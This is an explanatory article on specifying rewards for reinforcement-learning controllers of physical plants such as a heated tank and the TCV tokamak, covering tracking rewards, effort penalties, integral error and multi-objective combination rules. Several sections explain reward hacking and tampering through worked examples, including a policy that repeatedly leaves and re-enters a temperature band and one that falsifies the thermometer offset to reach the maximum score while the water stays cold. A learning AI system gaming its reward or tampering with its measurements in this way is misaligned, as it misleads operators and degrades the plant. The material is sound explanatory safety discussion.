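# Reward specification for learned controllers of physical systems, and how well it resists reward hacking

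## What is a learned plant controller, and what does it mean to game its reward?

In control engineering, a plant is any physical system that someone wants to control, such as a water tank, a distillation column, or the magnets around a fusion plasma. A controller is the device or program that sends the plant its commands. Engineers have traditionally designed controllers by hand, using a model of the plant and a lot of on-site tuning. In reinforcement learning, the engineer instead writes a numerical score, called the reward, and a learning algorithm searches by trial and error for the rule for choosing commands that collects the most reward. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a shift of attention from how to reach a goal to what the goal should be.

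The shift makes the controller's behavior depend heavily on the score. A rule can earn a high reward and still serve the engineer's purpose badly, and nothing in the learning algorithm detects the difference.

### The feedback loop

Hand-designed and learned controllers sit in the same loop. A sensor measures the plant, the controller turns the measurement into a command, an actuator (a heater, a valve, a magnet coil) carries the command out, the plant responds, and the sensor measures again. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the loop as three equations:

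- next state = f(state, command, disturbance)
- measurement = h(state, sensor noise)
- command = π(measurement, setpoint)

The state is the actual condition of the plant, and the setpoint is the value at which some quantity should stay. In this form the controller has no access to the state except through the measurement. (Many textbook treatments assume a perfect sensor, so that the two coincide.)

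A heated water tank is about the smallest plant that shows everything needed here. Its temperature T, in °C, changes each minute by

T_next = T + 0.1(20 + u − T)

where u is the heater command, from 0 to 100. The room is at 20 °C, and each unit of heater command adds one degree to the temperature at which the water finally settles. Every minute the water closes a tenth of the gap to that settling point. The setpoint is 60 °C, which takes a steady command of 40. The safe limit is 80 °C. The heater is strong enough to break it: at full power the water heads for 120 °C, and from a cold start at 20 °C it passes 80 in the ninth minute.

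The classical controller for such a job is the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. It computes the tracking error, which is the setpoint minus the actual value, and adds up three corrections, which are proportional to the present error, the error accumulated so far, and how fast the error is changing. With the proportional part alone, at four units of heat per degree of error, the tank settles at 52 °C, because it takes an error of 8 degrees to sustain a heater command of 32. The integral part supplies the missing heat because it keeps growing as long as any error remains. People turn to learned controllers for the cases that PID handles less well. Anzalone (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, calls PID reliable and well understood, but notes that operators must re-tune it for each machine configuration and that it works poorly with non-linear plants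 and with many interacting actuators.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the command is called an *action* and the controller a *policy*. The policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. A *reward* follows each action, a single number that measures how good the step was. For the tank, a natural reward is −|T − 60|, the negative of the size of the tracking error at the end of the minute. It is 0 when T is exactly 60 and negative otherwise.

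Training does not aim at the next reward, however. It aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards over a run, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten minutes away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Suppose one policy sets the heater to 40 from a cold start and leaves it there. Its rewards are −36, −32.4, −29.2 and so on towards zero, and its return is about −189. A second policy, also from a cold start, runs the heater at 100 for four minutes, at about 90 in the fifth, and at 40 from then on. Its rewards are −30, −21, −12.9, −5.6 and then zeros, for a return of about −63. A learning algorithm that tries many variations and shifts the network towards those with higher returns will move from something like the first policy to something like the second, without anyone specifying the initial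 burst of full power.

The fusion controllers differ from this mostly in scale. Tracey and colleagues trained a policy for the TCV tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel in Lausanne that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. The policy receives 92 sensor measurements along with the desired plasma shape, position and current, and sends voltages to 19 magnet circuits ten thousand times a second. A second network, the critic, estimates the current policy's expected return, and the algorithm uses those estimates to improve the policy.

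### Where the reward acts

All of that learning happened in a simulator, on 1,000 copies of the tokamak. The simulated sensors and power supplies had random noise, and the plasma properties varied from run to run. The team then froze the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and installed the policy on the real machine. There it is a fixed formula that converts measurements to voltages. Tracey and colleagues write that the reward "is not computed during deployment".

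This arrangement is usual but not universal. Schoellig and colleagues call it common in robotics, and Anzalone reports the same for many accelerator controllers. It is used because half-trained policies choose bad actions, and the chemical-engineering paper *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) rules out running them on production plants for reasons of safety and cost. The paper also notes that good simulators are expensive and do not exist for most processes, which leaves logged data from the real plant as the alternative.

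A frozen policy repeats the behavior that the reward selected during training, good or bad, rather than pursuing reward. Changing the reward afterwards has no effect until someone retrains the policy. In simulation, the designer can compute the reward from a tank's true temperature, which is stored in memory, instead of from the simulated thermometer's reading.

Some controllers continue to learn on the plant. Anzalone describes agents at CERN that learned from scratch to steer real particle beams, with a reward computed from measured beam positions. One learned to control eleven magnet settings in about half an hour of beam time. Schäfer, Krau and colleagues (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Problem Formulation in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy entirely on a small helicopter test rig. Bringing the average error under 4 degrees took 200,000 steps of a tenth of a second,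 or about five and a half hours. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a pH controller for open algae reactors that first imitated recordings of a PID controller and was then fine-tuned daily in operation. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) still lists online learning as future work for an industrial energy system already running a simulator-trained policy, feasible only with safer and more economical exploration.

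When a controller learns on the plant, its trial and error happens on real equipment. A tank at 60 °C passes its safe limit after four consecutive minutes of experimental full power. The policy also keeps changing, so the one running the plant differs slightly from the one engineers tested last week. The reward has to be computed from real instrument readings, because the true temperature is no longer stored in memory as it was in simulation. Those instruments are part of the physical system the policy acts on, so its actions can affect the machinery that computes its reward.

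### Reward hacking and reward tampering

The reward that someone writes down is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for what the designers want, which is usually longer and vaguer. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in a way that serves the designers' purpose badly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early and influential statement of the problem, described an objective with a clever, easy solution that "formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Its examples were mostly hypothetical and involved an office-cleaning robot. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects documented surprises from across machine learning, many of them reward hacks. It uses nearly the same definition, in which the agent finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward.

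Suppose the designer wants the tank's water to reach its setpoint of 60 °C, and gives one point each time the temperature enters the band from 59 to 61 °C. A controller that warms the water to 60 °C and holds it there earns only one point. A controller that repeatedly switches the heater off for a minute, letting the water drop to 56 °C, and then sets it to 76 for a minute to bring the water back to 60 °C earns thirty points an hour. Training will favour the second controller. This is a hack because the policy does what the formula rewards, but the water falls 4 degrees below the setpoint every two minutes and the switching wears the heater.

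How bad this is depends on the tank as well as the formula. In a tank so well insulated that it took a day to cool by a degree, the same bonus would be nearly harmless. Dharna and colleagues conclude that a reward and its environment need to be examined together, citing a boat-racing game in which an agent circled a lagoon to hit targets that kept reappearing. They also distinguish hacks of a flawed reward from hacks of a flawed training environment, though they admit the boundary is fuzzy. If the tank's simulator failed to cap the heater at 100, a policy could learn to command 400 and reach the setpoint in a single minute, and the simulator would need fixing. Anzalone gives an example closer to real plants, in which a beam-tuning agent improves a measure of how much of the beam gets through but neglects the limits on the beam's spread. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement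 Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) traces the formal theory of which rewards can be hacked to work by Skalse and colleagues in 2022.

*Reward tampering* is reward hacking that changes the reward signal, or the measurements it is computed from, rather than the plant's real condition. For example, the tank's controller could have one extra command, a calibration offset that the thermometer adds to its reading, and learn on the real tank with a reward of −|reading − 60|. From a cold start, the intended policy, with its burst of full power, returns about −63. A policy that leaves the heater off and sets the offset to +40 returns exactly 0, the best possible score, even though the water is at room temperature. In a simulator that computes the reward from the true temperature, changing the offset would not raise the return.

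Amodei and colleagues count tampering as one form of reward hacking. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the two as separate, and divide tampering into interference with the reward function and interference with its inputs. The offset is an example of the second kind. They say the problem arises when the agent acts in the same environment that computes its reward, most clearly when it learns during deployment. They expected many of their results to carry over in some form to training in separate phases, but did not work that out. The broader usage of Amodei and colleagues suits plants well enough, since a controller that idles while relying on a falsified reading and one that repeatedly moves in and out of a band both raise the score while making the plant run worse.

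### Ordinary faults and bad training

Many control failures involve no gaming. Suppose the tank's thermometer ages and reads 5 degrees low. Any competent controller, PID or learned, will then bring the reading to 60 and the water to 65. The measurement is wrong, as in the tampering case, but the error didn't come from a search for reward. This is a control fault, and replacing the thermometer fixes it.

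A badly trained policy also differs from one that games its reward, because it scores poorly on the reward it was trained to maximise. Schäfer and colleagues' first helicopter set-up produced policies of this kind. They missed the target angle by nearly 7 degrees on average, and none of the ten training runs ever reached the 4-degree goal. The policies used only 2.8 volts on average, against 21.5 for the improved version, but the reward contained no energy term that they could have gamed by using less. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been doing almost nothing.

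Comparing the proxy return with the real outcome helps distinguish reward hacking from bad training. A hacked reward produces a high return and a poor outcome, while bad training produces poor results on both. More training tends to fix bad training but reinforce reward hacking, which fits Amodei and colleagues' definition of a wrong objective as one that leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". The comparison only works if someone measures the outcome independently of the proxy. Even then, the cause can be unclear. If a policy performs well in the simulator and poorly on the plant, it may have exploited a bug, or the simulator may just model the plant slightly inaccurately.

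### Three meanings of "bounded"

Engineers often hope that a controller with a tight physical target has little to gain from gaming it. The word "bounded" turns up in most versions of this hope, with at least three meanings. A *bounded target* is an objective that is best met at a stated value or range, so that going past it gains nothing. Its opposite is an *open-ended objective*, under which more of the measured quantity always scores better. A *bounded reward* is one whose numerical value cannot exceed a fixed cap, whatever it measures. A *safe limit* is a boundary in the plant's state that must not be crossed, whatever the reward. The tank can have any one of them without the other two:

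| Rule for the tank | Bounded target | Bounded reward | Safe limit | What the best policy does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each minute between 59 and 61 °C earns the current price of hot water, which has no ceiling | yes | no | no | holds the band |
| Reward is T/(T + 100) | no | yes, below 1 | no | full power, towards 120 °C |
| Reward is T, and a cut-off trims any heater command that would take the water past 80 °C | no | no | yes | sits at 80 °C |

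The first row needs its odd price because a fixed reward that depends only on temperature and peaks at 60 °C is always capped at its peak value, which is 0 for −|T − 60|. Bounded targets therefore tend to come with bounded rewards, which may be why people confuse the two. The second row shows that a bounded reward does not imply a bounded target, because hotter water can still score better when the reward is capped. A cap does not prevent tampering either, since the doctored thermometer reached the cap of 0 exactly. Amodei and colleagues made the same point about capping the reward of a cleaning robot, which could still close its eyes to avoid seeing dirt.

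A reward can also mention a setpoint and still lack a bounded target. The controller received the bonus each time the temperature entered the 59 to 61 °C band, so more entries always meant a higher score.

A bounded target also doesn't contain a safe limit. The reward −|T − 60| is −21 for water at both 81 °C and 39 °C, although 81 °C is past the limit and 39 °C is only lukewarm. Schoellig and colleagues therefore write the objective and the constraints as separate parts of the control problem. Anzalone argues that the hard limits of an accelerator cannot be penalties in the reward, because a single violation may do irreversible damage. But he finds that accelerator projects have so far relied mainly on reward penalties and cautious clipping of the commands.

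## How is the reward for one setpoint written?

A learning algorithm can use the tank's single setpoint, 60 °C, only after someone turns the tracking error into a score. The formula −|T − 60| is one of several in common use. All of them give the best score at 60 °C, but they differ greatly in how they weigh a small, lasting error against a large, brief one, and some are much easier to learn from than others.

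### The common forms

E is the size of the tracking error in °C. The table compares ten minutes at an error of 1 °C with one minute at an error of 10 °C. Points lost are counted relative to water that stays at exactly 60 °C for the same time. The constants in the last four formulas are illustrative.

| Form | Reward each minute | Points lost, ten minutes at 1 °C | Points lost, one minute at 10 °C |
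|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −E² | 10 | 100 |
| Absolute error | −E | 10 | 10 |
| Exponential | exp(−E/2) | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Gaussian | exp(−(E/2)²) | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Tolerance band | 1 if E is at most 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Saturating, "good" = 0.5, "bad" = 5 | 2/(1 + 19^z), at most 1, with z = (E − 0.5)/4.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Squared error penalises the brief excursion ten times as much as the long, small one. It is the usual cost in classical optimal control, where the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands for a linear plant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) used the negative of such a cost as the reward, so that learned and classical controllers would optimise the same objective. The drawback is that errors close to the setpoint barely affect the reward. Removing an error of 0.1 °C gains only 0.01 points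 a minute, which is easily lost in the noise of training.

Absolute error penalizes every degree equally, so the two cases receive the same total penalty. Schäfer and colleagues used it for their helicopter rig. Process engineers have long judged controllers by the totals of squared error and absolute error over time. Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021) list both totals among their measures in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers*, as integral squared error and integral absolute error.

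The remaining forms are bounded rewards, with a cap of 1 per minute. The exponential is steepest right at the setpoint, which gives it a sharp peak. The Gaussian is rounded at the top, so for small errors it behaves like squared error. Making the Gaussian ten times wider reverses the order in the table, because the single minute at 10 °C then loses 0.22 points and the ten minutes at 1 °C lose 0.025 in total. Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, used exponentials for a small simulated aircraft. The reward for each position coordinate was 0.5·exp(−0.37 × error in metres), which is 0.5 on the path, 0.35 one metre off it and 0.01 at ten metres. They say they shaped these terms to avoid punishing small deviations, but a Gaussian would do that better, since the exponential falls fastest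 over the first metre.

Some engineers use "exponential" for the opposite shape. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026) define an exponential penalty, −(exp(αE) − 1), which has no lower limit and gets steeper as the error grows. With α = 0.5, the penalty is 6.5 points for the ten minutes and 147 for the one minute. They compared this form with absolute error and with two rewards for reducing the error, on a simulated first-order plant with noise, delays and attacks on its sensor signal. The absolute-error form had the higher steady-state error and the slower recovery. Their agents adjusted the settings of a conventional controller rather than sending commands themselves, so the ranking may not hold for a network that drives the heater directly.

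A tolerance band rewards every minute spent inside it, unlike the bonus for entering the band, which encouraged the policy to leave and re-enter. Inside the band, the policy gains nothing by moving from 59.1 to 60 °C. Outside it, an error of 2 °C scores no better than one of 30 °C. A small change in the band's width can also change the score sharply. With a band of ±0.9 °C instead of ±1 °C, the ten minutes at an error of 1 °C would lose 10 points instead of none.

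### Where a saturating reward goes flat

Tracey and colleagues used the saturating form in the last row for the TCV tokamak. The designer sets two error sizes, "good" and "bad". An error at or below "good" earns the full reward of 1, an error equal to "bad" earns 0.1, and for larger errors the reward falls quickly towards zero.

With the tank's thresholds, the reward is 0.84 for an error of 1 °C, 0.55 for 2 °C, 0.004 for 10 °C, 0.000006 for 20 °C and practically zero for 40 °C. Water at 80 °C, the safe limit, therefore scores almost the same as water at 100 °C, whereas a reward based on absolute error would separate them by 20 points a minute. A controller that is already far from the setpoint has almost no incentive to choose the less dangerous of two bad states.

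The flat region also makes learning harder. From a cold start, the tank is 40 °C below its setpoint, and a minute of full power that brings it up to 30 °C raises the reward by less than a hundred-millionth. Early in training, the algorithm therefore gets almost no signal that heating helps until the tank comes within about ten degrees of the setpoint by luck.

Designers often deal with very large errors by ending the run. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) describes a flight controller trained with a tracking reward that is zero for every error above 300 degrees per second, and with training runs that stopped early when the error grew too large. Ending a run forfeits the positive rewards still to come, so it works as a penalty. With a negative reward such as −E, ending early would be an advantage because it avoids further negative rewards. Schäfer and colleagues,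 whose rewards were negative, therefore multiplied the final reward by the number of steps remaining.

### Narrow and changing rewards on a tokamak

Moving the two thresholds closer to zero makes the reward more demanding. Tracey and colleagues point out that this should hardly matter in theory, since a smaller error still scores better and the best policy should stay about the same. In practice the training method follows slopes. Loose thresholds give a slope far from the target but little incentive to remove the last bit of error, and tight thresholds do the reverse. (Even in theory the shape can matter when the plant forces a choice between a long small error and a short large one, as in the table.)

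They first tested this in simulation on a simple task, holding a plasma in the shape it had when the learned controller took over. Training with the original thresholds of 0.005 and 0.05, presumably in metres, gave an average shape error of 0.567 cm over five runs. A narrow reward, with thresholds of 0 and 0.025, reduced the error by 65%, to 0.201 cm. The error in plasma current also fell, from 0.353% to 0.238%.

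A third version tightened the reward during training. "Good" stayed at 0 while "bad" shrank from 0.1 to 0.025 over six million updates, so that the policy could learn the rough task first. This version reached 0.490 cm, no significant improvement on the original. The paper suggests this is because the value of a given plasma state changes with the reward, and the critic's estimates of future reward lag behind. The random variation in commands also tends to shrink as training proceeds, which leaves less exploration by the time the reward becomes strict.

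The narrow reward failed on a harder task, in which the controller had to form a "snowflake", a plasma with two X-points (places where the magnetic field within the plasma's cross-section is zero), and then bring the two points together. Policies trained on the narrow reward from the start had an average X-point error of 1.199 cm, against 0.669 cm for the original reward, and their shape error was about four times as large. They typically failed to bring the second X-point in at the right place. A policy received almost no reward for a misplaced point, and almost no more for moving it slightly closer. This problem did not arise when the task was to hold an existing shape, because the plasma started where the reward was already high.

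Training in two stages worked much better. Policies trained first on the original reward and then on the narrow one reached an X-point error of 0.289 cm. Training the same starting policies further on the original reward only reduced the error to 0.541 cm, so most of the gain came from the changed reward. Shape and current were slightly worse than with further training on the original reward, but not significantly.

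The team then ran the controllers on the real machine. The errors below, in centimetres, are for the shape in the first task and the X-points in the second.

| Task and controller | Simulation | TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a shape, earlier controller | 0.688 | 1.209 |
| Hold a shape, updated training, original reward | 0.350 | 0.698 |
| Hold a shape, updated training, narrow reward | 0.178 | 0.863 |
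| Snowflake, earlier controller | 3.46 | 3.66 |
| Snowflake, reward shaped for X-points | 0.27 | 1.74 |

On the shape task, the narrow reward halved the error in simulation but raised it by about a quarter on the TCV tokamak. Tracey and colleagues suspect the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range used in training. The error started low and grew over the one-second run, which is consistent with a policy tuned closely to simulated plasmas that differed slightly from the real one. Each tokamak figure comes from a single experiment, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

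The snowflake result partly carried over to the machine. The paper's text reports a 59.7% reduction in X-point error there, although the figures in its table work out to about 52%. The controller brought the X-points from 34 cm apart to 6.7 cm. But the plasma's vertical oscillations grew, and the controller lost the plasma about 0.58 seconds after taking over. The 1.74 cm figure covers only the time before that.

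### How an effort penalty leaves an offset

Designers often add a penalty on the size of the command to save energy or reduce wear on the equipment. In the tank, this penalty changes the temperature at which the water settles, and the change is easy to calculate.

With a constant command u the water settles at 20 + u, so the tracking error is 40 − u. Suppose the reward is the negative of squared error plus λ times the squared command. Once the tank has settled, each minute costs

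(40 − u)² + λu²

Setting the derivative to zero gives −2(40 − u) + 2λu = 0, and so

u = 40/(1 + λ)

For λ = 0.1 the best command is 36.4, which holds the water at 56.4 °C, a steady-state offset of 3.6 degrees. Further training will not remove this offset, because the policy is already optimal for this reward. The offset disappears only if λ is zero. The squared error is flat at the setpoint, so letting the water settle a fraction of a degree short adds almost nothing to the error penalty and saves some effort.

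With absolute error, a small enough effort weight λ leaves no offset. The penalty is now (40 − u) + λu² for commands up to 40. One more unit of heat removes one degree of error, which lowers the penalty by one point, but it also adds about 2λu points for effort. At u = 40 the added effort penalty is 80λ. With λ = 0.01 this is 0.8, less than the one point gained, so the policy heats the water to the full 60 °C. With λ = 0.1 it is 8, so the policy cuts back until 2λu = 1, which happens at u = 5, and the water reaches only 25 °C. An offset appears once λ exceeds 1/80, so a designer who sees perfect tracking with a small weight and then raises it may get a nearly cold tank.

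Both results assume that later minutes count in full. Discounting makes the offset larger because effort is penalized immediately, while most of the warmth arrives later. A unit of heat adds 0.1 °C at the end of the first minute, 0.09 °C at the end of the next, and so on, for a total of one degree-minute. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total is only 0.53. The squared-error policy with λ = 0.1 then settles at 53.6 °C, and the absolute-error policy with λ = 0.01, which had no offset without discounting, settles at 46.3 °C. With γ = 0.99, they settle at 56.1 and 60 °C.

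One remedy is to penalise only departures from the command that holds the setpoint, for example λ(u − 40)². This works as long as the designer knows that command. If the room cools to 10 °C, the tank needs a command of 50, and with squared error and λ = 0.1 the reward is highest with the water at 59.1 °C. Mysore and colleagues similarly penalised each motor of their quadrotor for departing from 34% power, the average at which the drone had hovered under a well-tuned PID controller.

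Schäfer and colleagues' improved set-up included an action penalty with a weight of 0.25. They judged the policies mainly by mean absolute error and did not evaluate steady-state deviation. Mean absolute error combines the error while the helicopter is moving to a new angle with the error after it has settled, so it cannot show whether the penalty left an offset.

### Integrated error

An offset can also appear when the reward contains no effort penalty. A policy trained in a simulated 20 °C room might learn to command 40 + 4(60 − T), where T is the water temperature. It holds the water at exactly 60 °C in that room, but in a 10 °C room the water settles at 58 °C. A more elaborate function of the current temperature wouldn't solve this, because it would still output one fixed command at 60 °C, and that command is right for only one room temperature.

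If the water has been too cold for a long time, the plant must need more heat than expected, but the current reading alone doesn't show this. Adding the accumulated error to the observations gives the policy that information. If the policy responds to the accumulated error as the integral part of a PID controller does, it can only settle at zero error.

This removes offsets caused by not knowing the plant, but not those built into the reward. A policy with an effort penalty of λ = 0.1 would still earn the most reward at 56.4 °C, however much it could observe. To change that, the reward has to include the accumulated error as well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* adds the integral of the error to the plant's state, so that the quadratic cost includes it alongside the physical variables. At 56.4 °C the tank's accumulated error would grow by 3.6 every minute and pass 200 within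 the hour, and any penalty on its square would soon outweigh the saving in effort. The classical controller that minimises this cost has zero steady-state error after a step in the setpoint. A network trained on the same cost has the same incentive, but only approximates the solution.

Earlier learned controllers for TCV had a marked bias in plasma current. They were feed-forward networks, which compute each command from the present inputs alone and so cannot accumulate error over time. A recurrent network has memory and could learn to do this, but Tracey and colleagues considered it more likely to overfit to the simulator. They instead supplied the integrated error as an extra input, calculated as the average of all plasma-current errors since the start. In simulation, over one-second runs with three random seeds, the bias in plasma current fell considerably, though the shape errors were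 slightly higher.

They chose an average rather than an integral because it keeps the network's inputs in a convenient numerical range. Under a constant error, however, the average levels off at that error, while an integral keeps growing. Adding 20 times the average error to the tank policy above would raise the water in the cold room from 58 to 59.6 °C, where it would stay. This may not matter in a plasma experiment that lasts a second or two, but it would in a tank that runs for months.

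More recent fusion work measured the benefit directly. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, trained a policy to control the height of a plasma, using a simulator rebuilt from the data of one discharge. They tested it on a simulation of a different discharge, with sensor noise, bias and delay. The task was to raise the plasma by 50 mm, hold it there and bring it back. They scored tracking by an integral of the absolute error multiplied by time, which counts late errors more heavily and so is sensitive to a lasting offset:

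| Controller | Time-weighted error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Typical coil voltage (V) |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 6.67 | 35.7 |
| LQR | 96.07 | 37.7 |
| LQR with integral | 9.20 | 36.8 |
| Learned policy | 14.14 | 24.4 |
| Learned policy with integral | 3.06 | 30.3 |

Adding the integral took the learned policy from tracking less than half as well as PID to tracking more than twice as well. Coil effort rose by about a quarter but stayed below PID's. LQR without an integral never stayed within 5 mm of the target long enough to count as settled, which Xing and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between its model and the test plant. They describe the learned version's integral as an extra observation, a small correction added to the voltage, or both, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement the network learned to make. They made this comparison only in simulation. In seven representative discharges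 on the real tokamak, the learned controller's average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, comparable to PID's, with less actuator effort.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Adviser-Actor-Critic*, are more sceptical of integrated error as an observation. They argue that it enlarges the network's input without always improving performance, and can cause overshoot and oscillation. They instead leave the trained policy unchanged and adjust the setpoint it receives. Suppose a tank of water should be at 60 °C, but the policy always settles 2 degrees below the setpoint it is given. A separate PID controller, the "adviser", uses the real error to raise that setpoint to 62 °C, and the water then settles at 60 °C. Their stability analysis limits how strong the adviser's integral action may be, but it assumes that the plant and policy together behave like a simple linear second-order system. This assumption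 may not hold for a neural network, particularly far from the conditions it trained on.

Lawrence and colleagues built the integral into the policy. Their policy was a PID controller, and training could change only its gains. They trained it on a real water tank whose level it controlled, without using a simulator first. If such a controller settles with its integral gain above zero and its pump within limits, it settles without offset. The choice of reward affects how it gets there. A PID controller is less flexible than a large network, but plant engineers already understand it.

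*Physical AI* (2026) notes that integral action has a well-known failure, called windup, when the actuator reaches its limit. Suppose a controller for the tank commands 4 times the error plus 0.5 times the accumulated error. From a cold start, it commands more than full power for the first four minutes. The error keeps accumulating although the heater can deliver no more heat, and reaches about 110 degree-minutes. The accumulated error alone then adds 55 units of heat to the command when the water needs 40. The temperature overshoots to 62.5 °C and stays high until the excess accumulated error is gone. With an unlimited heater, the overshoot would be under half a degree. Lawrence and colleagues included a correction for windup with its own trainable weight, and Garcés and colleagues limited the accumulated error.

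Eliminating steady-state error entirely is also not always worth this effort. According to *Physical AI*, how much it matters depends on the task.

### Penalties on changes of command

None of the tracking rewards in the first table includes a term for the heater's output. A policy that reaches 60 °C by adjusting the heater smoothly therefore scores the same as one that produces the same temperatures with abrupt changes in heater output. Marquis and colleagues write that learned policies "often converge to high-gain bang-bang control schemes", meaning that they switch the actuator between the extremes of its range. This wears the hardware and works less well in practice than in simulation.

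The tank shows why this happens. With a pure tracking reward, the best policy removes the whole error in the next minute whenever the heater can do it. Solving T_next = 60 for the command gives

u = 40 + 9(60 − T)

so each degree of error calls for 9 units of heat. If the controller acts once a second instead of once a minute, it has far less time to correct the same error, and the figure rises to about 570 units per degree. Now let the thermometer be wrong by a tenth of a degree, first one way and then the other. The policy commands 97 for the low reading and 0 for the high one. The heater chatters between almost full power and off while the water stays close to 60 °C.

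None of this would appear in a simulator with a perfect thermometer, where the command would stay at 40 once the water reached 60 °C. A delay can cause similar trouble. If the once-a-minute policy's commands take effect a minute late, each correction overshoots, and the swings shrink by only about 5% a minute.

The usual remedy is a penalty on the change in command, either β|u − previous u|, which Garcés and colleagues used, or β(u − previous u)², which Marquis and colleagues used. Neither penalizes a steady command, so unlike an effort penalty, neither gives the policy a standing reason to run the tank cold. Both can slow the controller down, though. Starting a cold tank with a burst of full power and then cutting back to 40 moves the heater by 160 units in total, while switching it to 40 and waiting moves it by only 40. With absolute error and no discounting, the burst saves about 290 points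 of tracking error, so under the absolute-value penalty, waiting scores better once β exceeds about 2.4 points per unit.

Mysore and colleagues give the clearest measurements on real hardware, though from 2020. Members of the same group had made earlier controllers for the quadrotor that flew smoothly in simulation but oscillated in real flight, where only one of dozens was controllable. That controller's motor commands had an oscillation peak at about 330 Hz, and it drew 22.87 amps, enough to overheat the motors. All the controllers trained with the new method could fly. Their oscillation peak was much smaller, at about 130 Hz, and they drew 5.86 amps on average, compared with 8.07 for a tuned PID controller. Their average tracking error was 4.20 degrees per second, compared with 5.19 for the earlier controller and 5.01 for PID.

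The earlier reward had a penalty on changes of command, but it was probably too weak. A jump across a motor's entire range subtracted 100 points, while one time step inside a tolerance band could add up to 1,000. The new reward put tracking, smoothness and motor power on the same scale from 0 to 1. Mysore and colleagues also gave the policy its own previous command as an observation, since it cannot avoid sudden changes without that information. But they changed the simulated pilot's inputs and the way the terms combine at the same time, so the improvement can't be attributed to the smoothness term alone.

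They also stopped training after about a million steps, although the simulated tracking error was still falling. Preliminary tests suggested that policies trained for longer sent noisier commands to the real motors.

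## How are several physical requirements combined in one reward?

Most plants must meet several requirements. The tank's operator may want water at 60 °C, a heater that doesn't switch on and off rapidly, and a margin below the 80 °C safe limit. A learning algorithm needs a single number, so the designer scores each requirement separately and combines the scores. The rule for combining them determines how much of one requirement a policy can give up in exchange for another.

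### Four rules applied to the tank

Each requirement gets a score from 0 to 1. One score measures tracking, and another measures how smoothly the heater command changes. The third measures the safety margin, based on the highest water temperature in the past hour. It is 1 up to 60 °C and falls linearly to 0 at 80 °C. Suppose a policy overshot to 78 °C within the past hour while warming the tank, and now holds the water close to 60 °C with few changes of command. It scores 0.9 for tracking, 0.9 for smoothness and 0.1 for safety.

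The weighted sum multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. If the weights are equal and total 1, the result is the mean. The product multiplies the scores. A gated reward counts performance only once the policy meets a safety threshold. For example, the policy could receive only its margin score until that score reaches 0.5 (a peak of 70 °C), and from then on receive 1 plus the mean of the other two scores.

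SmoothMax, which Tracey and colleagues used on the TCV tokamak, is a weighted average whose weights also depend on the scores themselves:

SmoothMax = Σ wᵢxᵢe^(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢe^(αxᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a score, wᵢ is its fixed weight, and α sets how strongly the rule favours the high or low scores. Despite the name, designers use it with a negative α, which makes it behave like a soft minimum. With α = −5 and equal weights, each score of 0.9 has a factor of e^(−4.5), or 0.011, and the score of 0.1 has a factor of e^(−0.5), or 0.607. The total is then

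(0.9 × 0.011 + 0.9 × 0.011 + 0.1 × 0.607) / (0.011 + 0.011 + 0.607) ≈ 0.13

The poor score gets about 96% of the weight. At α = −1 the total would be 0.48, and at α = 0 it would equal the mean, 0.63. Tracey and colleagues rule out positive values of α, which would emphasise what the controller already does well.

The table shows how each rule responds when the policy improves one score by 0.1.

| Rule | Scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | Margin raised to 0.2 | Tracking raised to 1.0 |
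|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.633 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Product | 0.081 | 0.162 | 0.090 |
| Gated | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| SmoothMax, α = −5 | 0.128 | 0.240 | 0.124 |

The mean gives both improvements equal value. A policy could therefore raise tracking to 1.0 and let the margin fall to 0 without lowering its reward. If the margin has a larger weight, tracking or smoothness must improve more to offset the same loss of margin, but a large enough improvement may still do so.

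If the scores are multiplied together, a score of 0 on any requirement makes the whole reward 0. When all the scores are above 0, the policy can still make up for a lower score on one requirement with a proportionally higher score on another. For example, doubling the margin score from 0.1 to 0.2 offsets a fall in the smoothness score from 0.9 to 0.45. The product also becomes harsher as requirements are added, since ten scores of 0.9 multiply to only 0.35. When one score is close to 0, changing the others barely affects the reward, so the algorithm has little to learn from.

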